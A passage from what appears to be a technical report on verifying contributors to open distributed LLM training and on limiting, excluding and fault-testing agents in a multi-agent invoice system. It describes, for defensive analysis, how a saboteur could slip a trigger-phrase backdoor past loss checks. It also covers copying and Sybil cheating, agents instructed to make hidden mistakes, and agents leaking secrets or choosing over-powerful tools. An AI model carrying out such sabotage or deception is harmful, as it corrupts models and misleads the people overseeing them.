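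These checks confirm that the worker ran the right model on the right problem, but not that everything it reports is true. Workers also ran the programs that the model wrote, and the listed checks only test whether reported rewards are within set bounds. A worker might therefore be able to report that a failed program had passed its tests. For a mathematics problem, a validator could compare the final answer with the known one using little computation.

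### Paying for useful updates with Gauntlet

Repeating a computation is a good check when everyone should do exactly the same thing. But in an open training run, a participant may do better by using more data than the instructions require. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, therefore designed Gauntlet to reward contributions for their effect. They used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could join through Bittensor, a blockchain network that paid participants in tokens worth real money.

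In each round, every participant (or "peer") trains its copy of the model and posts an update online where the others can read it. A validator first runs quick checks on many peers, looking for updates that are missing, outside the time window or in the wrong format. Each peer also sends a few of its model's parameters, which the validator compares with its own. Because every shared update moves each parameter by the same amount, the validator can roughly estimate from the average difference how many rounds the peer has drifted from the validator's model, and the limit is three rounds.

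The validator also picks five peers at random for a test that takes more computation. It measures the model's loss, or how badly the model predicts text, on a random sample of data. Then it applies a small part of one peer's update and measures the loss again. If the loss falls from 2.900 to 2.897, the peer scores 0.003. An update that raises the loss gets a negative score.

These scores vary greatly from round to round, even when a peer's behavior doesn't change. Their order within a round is more informative, so the validator ranks the five peers and updates a long-term rating for each. It uses OpenSkill, a rating system from multiplayer games, where players also have to be compared even though they rarely all meet.

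A peer could earn a good rating without doing the work by copying another peer's update before the round closes. Gauntlet therefore assigns each peer its own data and compares how much the peer's update helps on that data with how much it helps on random data. An update normally helps most on the data used to produce it, so a copied update should do no better on the copier's assigned data than on random data.

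One comparison is unreliable, so the validator keeps a running average μ, counting +1 when the update helps more on the assigned data and −1 when it helps less:

new μ = γ × old μ + (1 − γ) × (+1 or −1)

The constant γ sets how slowly the average changes. If an honest peer's update does better on its own data in 80% of comparisons, its μ will settle around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while a copier's will settle around zero. With γ = 0.9, chance would typically move the copier's μ by about 0.2 in either direction, so a copier could still earn a little in lucky periods. Each failed quick check also multiplies μ by 0.75, so three failures in a row cut it by more than half.

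A peer's score is its rating multiplied by μ. The system combines the updates of the 15 peers with the highest scores, giving each update equal weight. It pays every peer based on its score, including those outside the top 15.

The resulting model did about as well as a centrally trained one of the same size on three standard tests. Its loss fell faster than the central model's in the first half of the run, which suggests that some peers processed extra data to earn more. Since nobody knows how much data the peers used, the comparison does not show that the open run was as efficient.

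### When splitting an identity pays

An operator could try to earn more by dividing its computers among several peers. To discourage this, Gauntlet subtracts the lowest peer's score from every score, squares the result to get each peer's weight, and pays in proportion to the weights. If the lowest score is zero, one peer scoring 10 gets a weight of 100, while two peers scoring 5 get 25 each, or 50 together.

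The deterrent depends on how much an operator's scores fall when it splits its computers between two peers. If each half still scored 8, the two peers would earn 64 each, or 128 together, which is more than the operator would earn with one peer. In general, the operator is better off with one peer only if halving the computing power lowers the score by more than 29%. In the simulations by Lidin and colleagues, a peer with twice the data earned a clearly higher rating, but that result alone does not guarantee a drop of this size throughout a live run.

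The lowest score also matters, because a peer's μ can be negative:

| Lowest score of any peer | Weight of one peer scoring 10 | Combined weight of two peers scoring 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 18 |
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| −10 | 400 | 450 |

An operator might therefore profit from splitting by registering an extra peer that performs terribly on purpose. A designer could prevent this by treating negative scores as zero before squaring them.

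An operator with ten names might also get around the rule by training once on the assigned data of all ten and posting nearly the same update under each. Every name would then have a strong update that had used its own data. Mixing the ten sets of data would reduce the difference between assigned and random data, which might lower μ enough to make this fail, but the published simulations did not test it.

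Squaring scores also encourages honest strangers to merge, since two people who each score 5 would double their combined income if they could score 10 together. Lidin and colleagues wanted fewer, stronger peers, but this leaves fewer people in control of the training.

### Covenant-72B

The same research group later used Gauntlet for a much larger run. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that they trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens with open participation. Peers trained for 30 steps before sharing each update, which they compressed by a factor of more than 146 for sending over ordinary internet connections.

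They compared the model with two older ones that their developers had trained in data centres, LLM360's K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. The figures are percentages of right answers on tests of knowledge and common sense, before any training as a chat assistant:

| Test | Covenant-72B (1.1 trillion tokens) | K2 (1.4 trillion) | LLaMA-2-70B (2 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
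| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

The open run therefore produced a model of similar quality to the centrally trained ones, using less training data. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and methods could account for some of the results. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so matching it does not put the model near the best models of 2026.

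On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and 16.9 contributed to the model. At least 70 different peers contributed over the whole run. The system could accept up to 20 updates per round, so the validator probably left places empty instead of filling them with rejected updates. About 31% of submissions went unused. The reasons included failed checks, low quality and suspected copying, but the paper gives no count for each, so the figure is weak evidence of how many peers were dishonest.

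Hardware also limited open participation, since each peer needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which excludes most individuals. Fewer peers contributed than planned, so the team changed the training schedule midway to reach the intended amount of data.

### Pluralis-8B and checks on admission

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that relied much more on checks at admission. The run trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens between May and June 2026. The 330 contributor nodes were mostly consumer graphics cards, with up to about 60 taking part at a time. Each held only one section of the model, so the company Pluralis could use machines far too small for Covenant-72B.

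A central service called the Authorizer decided who could join. It checked each machine's speed and memory, whether other machines could reach it, and whether it was running an unmodified copy of the software. The Authorizer then issued a short-lived signed credential, so Pluralis could remove a node by not renewing its credential. Of the 612 clients that applied, counted by internet address, 208 got in at least once. Most rejections came when the run was full.

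Pluralis calls the run permissionless, which is true only in the sense that contributors did not need a person's approval. They still had to identify themselves to the Authorizer.

The software check was important because a worker with modified software could presumably exaggerate how many samples it had processed. Workers with copies of the same section periodically averaged part of their parameters, with more weight for those that had processed more samples. In the published procedure, each worker counts its own samples, so an exaggerated count would give it more influence over the average. A program's report that it is unmodified is weak evidence unless protected hardware confirms it, and the description of the Authorizer does not mention such hardware.

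Pluralis limited the damage from unreliable contributors by giving them less important jobs. Only its own machines calculated the averages and ran the first and last sections of the model. A newcomer whose copy was out of date spent 400 steps receiving updates without affecting the average, then another 100 processing data before its parameters were included in it. This protected the run from a slow download, but not from a hostile worker, who could wait 500 steps.

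The run handled departures well. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, and when many left together around step 40,000, the loss recovered within a few thousand steps. The model's loss stayed close to that of a central comparison run, which lasted 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Per unit of available computing power, the open run processed data at 63% of the rate of a central baseline.

### Who has to trust the validator

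Developers often call these systems "trustless". Jaghouar and colleagues apply the word to the volunteers' computers, but describe the validators, the training cluster and the servers that distribute the model as trusted. The operator does not have to trust the workers because the validators check their work, but the workers still have to trust the validators.

| Run | What strangers contributed | Main check | Whom contributors had to trust |
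|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet's first run | Updates to the model | Change in loss, and assigned against random data | The validator with the largest stake |
| Covenant-72B | Updates to the model | The same, with updates rescaled to a typical size | The validator that selected updates |
| INTELLECT-2 | Attempts at problems | Fingerprints of the computation, sampled at random | Prime Intellect's validators and central servers |
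| Pluralis-8B | Work on one section of the model | Hardware, software and identity on admission | The Authorizer and Pluralis's own machines |

In Gauntlet's first run, several validators could score peers. Each staked tokens that it could lose for dishonesty, and Bittensor combined their scores to set the payments. But only the validator with the largest stake supplied the list of the top 15 peers and the saved copies of the model for newcomers, so neither job could tolerate a failure by that validator, however many peers took part.

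A dishonest validator in that position could select its accomplices or give newcomers an altered model. Other peers would have a reason to follow its list, because their scores would fall if their models differed from the validator's. They could download the same updates and repeat the loss tests, which might expose cheating but would not replace the validator. Lidin and colleagues say later versions could spread these jobs among several validators.

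Contributors also depend on whoever controls the payments, and even a perfect check of model updates could not protect them if those payments stopped. Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, later left Bittensor. According to BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of having much more control than the network's public image suggested. The company's complaints included suspended token payments to its projects. BTC-ECHO stressed that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations.

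### Sabotage that the checks could miss

Bittensor paid for useful updates, so participants had a motive to copy or skip work. The success of Gauntlet's first run and Covenant-72B is therefore some evidence that the checks kept free riding at a tolerable level. It is much weaker evidence about sabotage, because nobody knows whether a capable saboteur took part. Gauntlet's published simulations compared an ordinary peer with one that used more data and one that had fallen behind. The failure tests for Pluralis-8B interrupted machines during averaging, but a machine that drops out is easier to handle than one that sends plausible but false data.

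Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet could miss some malicious behaviour, and that a peer could do damage before its score fell. If 25 peers take part and the validator runs its loss test on five of them each round, a peer in the top 15 that sends one harmful update has an 80% chance of avoiding the test. Gauntlet limits the damage by scaling all updates to the same length before combining them, and by moving each parameter by a fixed amount, so one enormous update cannot ruin the model.

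A patient saboteur would be harder to stop. It could train honestly on its assigned data and add a few examples that teach the model to give a dangerous answer when the input contains a rare phrase. The update would still lower the loss on ordinary text, and the random sample would almost never contain the phrase. Standard benchmarks would probably miss the sabotage for the same reason.

Squared payments would not deter this saboteur from using several names either. The top 15 peers have equal influence on the model, so someone who cares more about influence than income would want as many of those places as possible.

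## Limiting, excluding and readmitting participants

Checks miss some bad work and catch some of it only weeks later. How much harm an agent can do in the meantime depends on what the company allows it to read and do. The company therefore has to set each agent's permissions and decide when to withdraw or restore them.

### Believing an agent and permitting it to act

The coordinator may have no reason to let agent 3 pay invoices, even if it is almost certain that the agent reads them correctly. An agent's permissions matter most when trust in it proves mistaken or an attacker takes it over. The coordinator can therefore give a very reliable agent few permissions and let a doubtful one keep the few it needs for trial jobs.

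Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out the principle of least privilege in 1975: every program and every user should have only the permissions that the job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle to language-model agents at five levels, which would look like this for agent 3:

| Level | What agent 3 needs to check an invoice | What it can do without |
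|---|---|---|
| Tools | Look up orders, deliveries and earlier payments | Make payments |
| Use of a tool | Look things up while it has an open invoice | Look things up between jobs |
| Details of a request | Ask about the order named on the invoice | Ask about any order |
| Data returned | The items and prices on that order | The full price list |
| Delegation | Send a blurred scan to a helper program | Give the helper its own access to orders |

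Permissions should also end with the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting identity, and to require explicit authorisation for anything more. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) proposes creating a new agent for each task and giving it only the data for that task.

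However, the company cannot take back what an agent has already read. A supplier whose agents check 200 invoices from one vendor will learn most of that vendor's prices, even if each agent sees only one order at a time. If those prices are valuable, the coordinator should also limit how many of the vendor's invoices go to any one supplier.

Least privilege doesn't make an agent honest either. Agent 1 has to see the bribing vendor's invoices to check them, and it can still approve inflated amounts. But without access to the payment system, it cannot release the money or change the vendor's bank account.

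*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) says that an agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the current task requires them. Narrower access is hard to arrange because a language model can do so many different jobs. Agents also don't reliably limit themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

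### What narrow permissions cost

A designer can set lasting limits for each role, narrower limits for each task, or both, as *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much each adds, using tasks from an invented company with six departments. The fifteen permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company, counted from 1 point for the least risky to 3 for the riskiest, for a total of 31.

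Limiting permissions by department removed 27.9% of the points compared with giving every agent all fifteen permissions. Noyan then trained a small language model to read each task description and predict which permissions the task needed. Using both limits together removed 84.4%.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because it also counts necessary permissions that the model wrongly withheld. On 21% of the 100 test tasks, at least one was missing. Before the test, Noyan had set a limit of just under 10% for practical use. None of the settings he tried met it, either with his own model or with Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial one:

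| Model and setting | Unnecessary permissions per task, in points | Tasks missing a necessary permission |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, strictest | 0.42 | 27% |
| Small model, recommended | 0.53 | 21% |
| Small model, loosest | 0.97 | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, strictest | 0.67 | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest | 2.88 | 10% |

The exact figures may not apply to a real company, but the trade-off probably does. If agents checked 1,000 invoices a day and 21% of the jobs lacked a permission, an employee would face 210 requests a day and might soon approve them all without reading them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* adds that approval decisions rarely consider which permissions an agent already holds or how often it has asked.

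The invoice company has an easier problem, because its jobs are similar enough that someone can write the list of permissions by hand. It could automatically grant requests to read one more delivery record, but send requests involving payments to a person. If it uses a model to set permissions, it should keep the vendor's text away from that model. Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who alters the task description can obtain permissions the task does not need.

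### Trust and leaked secrets

Narrow permissions are of little use if agents pass confidential information to any colleague they trust. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) studies this in 1,488 exchanges between language-model agents, where one agent holds confidential information and another asks it for help. For example, a project manager may need personnel costs for a budget. The total payroll is enough, so a list of names and salaries would reveal too much.

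The researchers wrote 19 scenarios, set in companies, on a deep-sea expedition and in a colony on Mars. They ran each with the holder's trust in the other agent set to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Their first measure, the over-exposure rate, is the share of exchanges in which the holder's final answer goes beyond the minimum the task requires. The second, authorisation drift, is the variance of that rate across the three trust levels. For instance, rates of 12%, 42% and 50% give a drift of 0.0268.

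They also tried two remedies. One splits a secret among several holders, so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to reveal it. The other gives the holder anti-fraud instructions and checks its answers before they go out. The researchers tested the remedies separately, on two of the four models:

| Model and remedy | Exposure at trust 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% | 0.0243 |
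| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% | 0.0310 |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% | 0.0268 |
| DeepSeek, split secrets | 21% | 30% | 39% | 0.0055 |
| DeepSeek, instructions and checks | 10% | 33% | 40% | 0.0165 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% | 0.0783 |
| Llama-3-8B, split secrets | 15% | 25% | 38% | 0.0091 |
| Llama-3-8B, instructions and checks | 9% | 24% | 36% | 0.0128 |

Both remedies helped at high trust. Splitting secrets also cut DeepSeek's drift by 80%, but partly because exposure at low trust rose from 12% to 21%. Averaged over the three trust levels, exposure fell only from 35% to 30%. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise at low trust to extra messages that contained no personal data but still counted as slight exposure.

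Drift is a poor measure of safety by itself, since an agent that leaked every time would show no drift. When the researchers ran DeepSeek in AutoGen, a different framework for connecting agents, drift was only 0.0068, but exposure was 38% even at the lowest trust level.

The trust setting adjusts how strict the disclosure rules are and how much detail the holder gives, so the main result, more disclosure at higher settings, is partly built into the experiment. The instructions also contain sentences such as "You don't trust Jay at all" or "You trust Jay very much", which an agent could easily read as hints about whether to share. A better test would keep the disclosure rules fixed, show the holder different records of Jay's past behaviour, and see whether it reveals more when the record shows that Jay is reliable.

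Some of the disclosures also seem reasonable. In one scenario, a gold warehouse is on fire and the manager needs an employee's help to move the gold. Telling a trusted employee the password might save the company, but the strict version of the measure counts it as exposure.

Xu and colleagues conclude that trust makes agents more successful but less safe. However, the success rates they quote for Llama are the same as its exposure rates, so they are weak evidence of a benefit. The study therefore doesn't show how much useful work a stricter rule would prevent. This matters especially for the anti-fraud instructions, because warnings about hostile partners can also hinder honest agents.

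Telling an agent to distrust its partner did not reliably stop leaks. Limiting the data an agent can access is more reliable, because an agent that can look up only the total payroll cannot reveal anyone's salary. The coordinator should therefore use trust to decide which jobs to give an agent, and then give it only the data it needs for those jobs.

### How quickly distrust should grow

Some agents fail so often that the company is better off without them. Suppose honest agents fail on 5% of jobs and hostile ones on 40%, and that each agent's failures are independent. A hostile agent is eight times as likely to fail a job as an honest one, so each failure multiplies the odds that the agent is hostile by eight. Each success multiplies those odds by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63.

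If 5% of all agents are hostile, the odds for a new agent are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Two failures multiply them by 64, to 3.37, which is a probability of 77%. Three later successes reduce the odds to 0.85 and the probability to 46%. The same record means something quite different in a team where 30% of agents are hostile:

| Agent's record | Probability of being hostile, if 5% of agents are | If 30% are |
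|---|---|---|
| No jobs yet | 5% | 30% |
| One failure | 30% | 77% |
| Two failures | 77% | 96% |
| Two failures, then three successes | 46% | 87% |

One failure in the second team justifies as much suspicion as two in the first. How fast distrust should grow therefore depends on the assumption that most participants behave as expected, and the company should revise that assumption when circumstances change. For example, if the company stops vetting suppliers and lets anyone register, a figure of 5% from the old team may be far too low.

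*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* simulated players that update their beliefs about a partner in a similar way. These players often recognised selfish partners after a few interactions, but took longer to tell unconditional helpers from players like themselves, because both cooperate at first. A hostile agent that behaves well until it receives a large invoice is hard to detect for the same reason.

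The probability at which to exclude an agent depends on how much the company loses by excluding an honest agent or keeping a hostile one. If the company gains 1 from a right verdict and loses 4 from a wrong one, an honest agent is worth 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 per job, and a hostile one 0.60 − 1.60 = −1. If nobody else can do the work, the company does better by excluding the agent when its probability P of being hostile satisfies P × 1 > (1 − P) × 0.75, or P above 43%. The company should keep an agent at 30% and exclude one at 77%. At 46%, the choice makes little difference.

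If hostile agents make errors only on large invoices, so that each error costs 20, the threshold falls to 9%. It also falls if other agents can easily take over the work, because excluding an honest agent then costs the company less.

### Wrongful exclusion and delay

In this calculation, "hostile" means only that an agent fails on 40% of jobs. Agent 5, which misreads the decimal commas on German invoices, would look hostile if it received many of them. If its two failures have the same cause, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two, and the probability that it is hostile should be nearer to 30% than to 77%. The supplier should have a chance to explain the failures before the company permanently excludes the agent.

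The audits may be wrong too. Suppose auditors misjudge 5% of verdicts, recording some right verdicts as wrong and some wrong ones as right. An honest agent then appears to fail 9.5% of the time and a hostile one 41%. Two recorded failures raise the probability that an agent is hostile from 5% to 50%, instead of to 77% as they would if the audits were always right.

Waiting for more evidence protects honest agents but lets more hostile ones continue. The table shows what would happen if the company judged each agent on ten jobs:

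| Failures in ten jobs needed for exclusion | Honest agents excluded | Hostile agents excluded | Share of excluded agents that are honest, if 5% of all agents are hostile | Same share, if 30% are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 99% | 88% | 49% |
| 2 | 9% | 95% | 63% | 17% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 83% | 21% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 62% | 3% | 0.4% |

If 5% of agents are hostile, excluding every agent that fails twice would exclude more honest agents than hostile ones, because there are so many more honest agents. This is consistent with the earlier figure of 77%, which applied to agents that failed both of their first two jobs. The company should also count only recent failures. An honest agent fails twice in 40 jobs on average, so a rule that never dropped old failures would eventually exclude everyone.

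Requiring one more failure before exclusion lets a hostile agent do 2.5 more jobs on average. Slow audits can delay exclusion much longer. If a hostile agent checks 20 invoices a day and audit results take 15 working days, it can return about 120 wrong verdicts before the first result arrives. Planting invoices with known errors would probably reduce that damage more than excluding agents after fewer failures.

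Excluding an honest agent can also leave the team less able to tolerate its remaining hostile agents. A team of ten can tolerate three hostile (Byzantine) agents, but a team of nine can tolerate only two. If a team of ten has three hostile agents and the company excludes an honest one, the three hostile agents exceed the new limit. Excluding a hostile agent instead would leave two, which is within the limit.

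Hostile agents therefore have a reason to get honest ones excluded. For example, agents 1 and 9 could both make false complaints about agent 2. The coordinator can investigate such complaints, but should exclude agent 2 only on evidence that its accusers could not have invented, such as audit results or contradictory verdicts signed by agent 2.

### Forgiving accidental failures

Agents that retaliate against each other can turn a single mistake into a lasting conflict. Suppose agents 6 and 10 regularly extract text from scans for each other. Each gains 3 points if both work carefully and 1 point if both are careless. If only one is careless, it gains 5 points and the other gets nothing.

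Game theorists call this a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which careful work is cooperation and careless work is defection. In tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, a simple program called tit-for-tat did best. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

If both agents follow tit-for-tat and agent 6 is careless once by mistake, agent 10 is careless in the next round, while agent 6 copies agent 10's earlier careful work. They then swap every round, so each alternates between 5 points and 0 and averages 2.5. Another mistake may restore cooperation or leave both agents careless in every round.

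Discover's *Forgiveness Math* reports that even a few such mistakes cut tit-for-tat's average payoff by 25%. That is a drop from 3 to 2.25, and *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that 2.25 is no better than what two players get by choosing at random.

The loss can be larger still. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) gives a formula for the average payoff of players that follow tit-for-tat with occasional slips. If players cooperate by accident as often as they defect by accident, the average is 2.25. If accidental defection is nine times as likely, it is only 1.29. The second case seems more realistic for software agents, because it is easier to spoil a job by accident than to do one well by accident.

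Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, and it forgives a defection with some probability q. Two conditions keep a partner from exploiting this:

- A partner that defects once gains 5 − 3 = 2. If it then cooperates, it meets retaliation with probability 1 − q and loses 3. Defecting brings no net gain if 3(1 − q) is at least 2, so q can be at most 1/3.
- A partner that always defects gets 5 when the other player forgives and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4q. This is no more than the 3 it would get from cooperation if q is at most 1/2.

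Generous tit-for-tat forgives a third of defections, the most that the stricter condition allows. When one of two generous players defects by mistake, two retaliations follow on average before one of them forgives. As Discover notes, forgiveness must be unpredictable, because a partner that knew which defections would go unpunished could exploit them.

The limit of one-third applies only to these payoffs. If the reward for exploiting a cooperating partner were 4 instead of 5, the limit would be two-thirds. If it were 6, the limit would be zero. An agent that could gain a lot by cheating should therefore get less forgiveness.

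Forgiveness also works only when hostile players are under control. The mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund ran a simulation in which successful strategies spread. When the strategies were chosen at random, players that always defected won. When they added a small group of players that followed tit-for-tat almost exactly, the defectors took over at first but then ran out of players to exploit. The tit-for-tat players then spread, and generous players eventually replaced them.

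Later research supports some forgiveness but no universal rule. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) reports simulations with errors and alternating moves that produced a stable cooperative group in which a forgiving strategy was the most common. Populations that never forgave a defection did not sustain cooperation. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) concludes that players need to forgive more when their games with different partners affect one another. Such effects could easily occur in a team where agents retaliate against whoever sends the next job.

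### Rules for warning, restriction, suspension and return

Unlike a player in these games, the invoice company can investigate a failure and can withdraw one permission without ending the relationship, so it doesn't need to forgive at random. The following rules assume that 5% of agents are hostile and use the 43% threshold from above. The 75% threshold for suspension is a choice, and the company could lower it if errors were very expensive.

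| Step | When to take it | What changes | How the agent recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | After one failure, if the probability of hostility is below 43% | The supplier gets the evidence, and another supplier's agent checks similar invoices | About five successes offset one failure |
| Restriction | The probability is between 43% and 75%, or failures share a cause | The agent loses its payment limit and the kind of invoice it failed on | The supplier repairs the fault, and the agent passes tests on that kind |
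| Suspension | The probability is above 75%, or the agent signed contradictory verdicts | The agent loses all live access and receives only test invoices | The supplier explains the failures, and the agent passes enough tests |
| Return | The probability is below 43% again, and there is no evidence of deliberate fraud | The agent starts with a low payment limit and extra checks | Normal limits resume when the probability is back near 5% |

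An agent that fails its first two jobs reaches 77%, so the coordinator suspends it. Four successful tests lower the figure to 35%, and the agent can then return with a low limit. After nine successes, the figure is back at about 5%. The tests also let a wrongly suspended agent improve its record.

A warning should stay on record even if the next job goes well. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. According to Discover, this strategy would have won Axelrod's first tournament but came 24th of 63 in the second, where some opponents exploited it by defecting every other round. An agent could exploit a coordinator in the same way if each success erased the previous failure.

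Restricting participants quickly but excluding them slowly is a sensible way to balance the risks of delay and wrongful exclusion. If the coordinator mistakenly withdraws an agent's permission to make payments, it can restore that permission the next day, so it can act on moderate evidence. Permanent exclusion needs stronger evidence and a person's decision. It should also apply to the supplier responsible for the misconduct, or the agent could return under a new name.

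The tests must resemble the failed jobs, because reading nine typed invoices correctly would not show that agent 5 can now read German scans. Once the company has evidence of the bribe, it should not readmit agent 1 or agent 9 while the same person controls them, even if they pass the tests.

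## Testing the system with faulty participants

The rules for restricting and excluding agents rest on assumptions, for example that a hostile agent fails on 40% of its jobs. Before the team handles real payments, the company can test the rules by deliberately adding faulty agents to the team, which engineers call fault injection. The test should use audited invoices, so that the company knows the right answers, and a copy of the payment system that moves no money.

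### Start with a sound team and a single agent

The company should first run the team with ten working agents, because teams of language models often fail without any sabotage. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 1,600 records of ordinary runs from seven systems, which failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. The paper traced 44.2% of the problems to the systems' specification and design, 32.3% to agents working at cross purposes, and 23.5% to poor checking of the results.

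The models date from 2023 to 2025, so teams of newer models may fail less often. The study cannot show how much failure in an open system comes from malice, because its runs included no malicious agents. But it shows that a company preparing only for saboteurs would miss a lot of ordinary failure. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* likewise attributes many of the failures it describes to agents "failing incompetently".

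The company should also have one agent do the whole job alone. Cemri and colleagues note that teams often score only slightly better than single agents on standard tests, and a small gain may not justify the added risks. The single agent should get the same budget as the team, and could use it to check its own work several times. The comparison also helps explain failures. If an error persists when the agents cannot communicate, collaboration did not cause it. Yang and colleagues recommend such comparisons because researchers can easily mistake a weakness of one agent for a weakness of the team.

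### Replace one agent at a time

The company then replaces one sound agent with a faulty one and repeats the same invoices:

| Replacement | How to produce it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Block agent 3's replies, from the start in some runs and midway in others | Whether the others finish without it |
| Incompetent | Remove the decimal commas from the scans that agent 5 receives | Whether second opinions catch the errors |
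| Idle | Make agent 8 return "pay" without opening the invoice | Whether planted invoices expose it |
| Hostile | Make agent 1 approve inflated amounts from one vendor | How much money the team would pay before stopping it |

A silent agent may do little harm if others can take over its work. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), a self-organising team of 32 agents regained its earlier quality within one iteration after losing randomly chosen agents or a hub agent. The other three kinds of faulty agent are harder to deal with because they keep giving answers that look normal.

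*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests using a checklist of the 14 kinds of failure identified by Cemri and colleagues to find places to insert faults. It also suggests altering correct messages where one agent hands work to another.

The tester also has to confirm that each fault occurred. When researchers told GPT-3.5 to put errors in 20% of its lines of code, it put them in 1.6% on average. A team that performed well with that agent would have faced far fewer errors than the test intended.

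Using the same invoices in each run makes the comparison more precise, but some results will still change by chance. If the sound team has a 90% chance of getting each invoice right on every run, about 10% of the invoices it gets right the first time will go wrong the second time, even without a fault. Running the sound team twice shows how much of the loss in a later run with a fault is due to chance.

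### What to record

Counting only successes treats a wrong payment and a late one as equally bad. Suppose that a right result is worth 1, a wrong one costs 4, and a stalled one costs 0.5 in late fees. In 100 runs, one design gets 93 right and 6 wrong, and stalls once, for a total of 68.5. Another gets 90 right and 2 wrong, and stalls 8 times, for a total of 78. The second design is better even though it succeeds less often.

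The company should therefore record successes, wrong results and stalled runs separately, along with three other measures:

- **Time to detect a faulty agent**, both in days and in wrong verdicts that the team acted on. If the team never detects the agent, the record should say so, because leaving such runs out of the average would make detection look faster.
- **Sound agents wrongly excluded**, including in runs where every agent is sound.
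- **Cost**, including model calls, delays and the time people spend reviewing disputes.

Wrong results can be easy to miss. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, damaged messages between agents and found that 20.7% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign. When part of a message was missing, the share was 76.2%, because the next agent could still read the rest. *MAESTRO* (2026) also reports that failed runs often finish without an error signal, and that language models used as judges disagree about why a run failed.

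A full log of each run is worth keeping along with its result. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that records matching logs with and without a fault, so that a person can look for where the runs diverge.

### Teams with one faulty agent

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent at a time into six language-model teams of two to five members, without warning the other agents. They made agents faulty in two ways. In one, a language model rewrote an agent's instructions so that it would make hidden mistakes while appearing to do its job. In the other, a program intercepted the agent's messages and replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones.

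The teams wrote programs, solved trick arithmetic problems, translated ambiguous sentences and judged chatbot answers. The table shows average scores out of 100 with GPT-4o. The last column averages the losses from both methods across GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

| Structure | All agents sound | Rewritten instructions | Altered messages | Average loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: each agent passes its work to the next | 67.2 | 30.1 | 44.1 | 23.7 |
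| Flat: agents discuss the work as equals | 67.5 | 56.9 | 60.5 | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical: one agent directs or judges others, who also talk to each other | 67.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 | 5.5 |

One sound GPT-4o agent working alone scored 60.5. By these figures, a linear team scores lower than the single agent if more than 18% of its runs include an agent with rewritten instructions. For a flat team the limit is 66%, while a hierarchical team scores slightly higher than the single agent even if every run includes such an agent.

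This comparison assumes that the single agent is never faulty. When Huang and colleagues made a single GPT-3.5 agent faulty, its score fell from 48.0 to 21.7 when they rewrote its instructions and to 31.7 when they altered its messages. Every team structure with one faulty member scored higher than the faulty single agent. *ResMAS* (2026) similarly reports that teams withstand random agent failures better than a single agent does. The invoice company's choice therefore depends on whether it can find one agent it trusts much more than the team's members.

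The averages also combine tasks with very different results. A faulty agent lowered the teams' scores by 22.6 points on programming but only 4.7 on translation. Some teams improved when the program altered their messages, because a planted error led them to recheck the work and find an older mistake too. A company should therefore test its team on its own invoices and count the results that improve as well as those that get worse.

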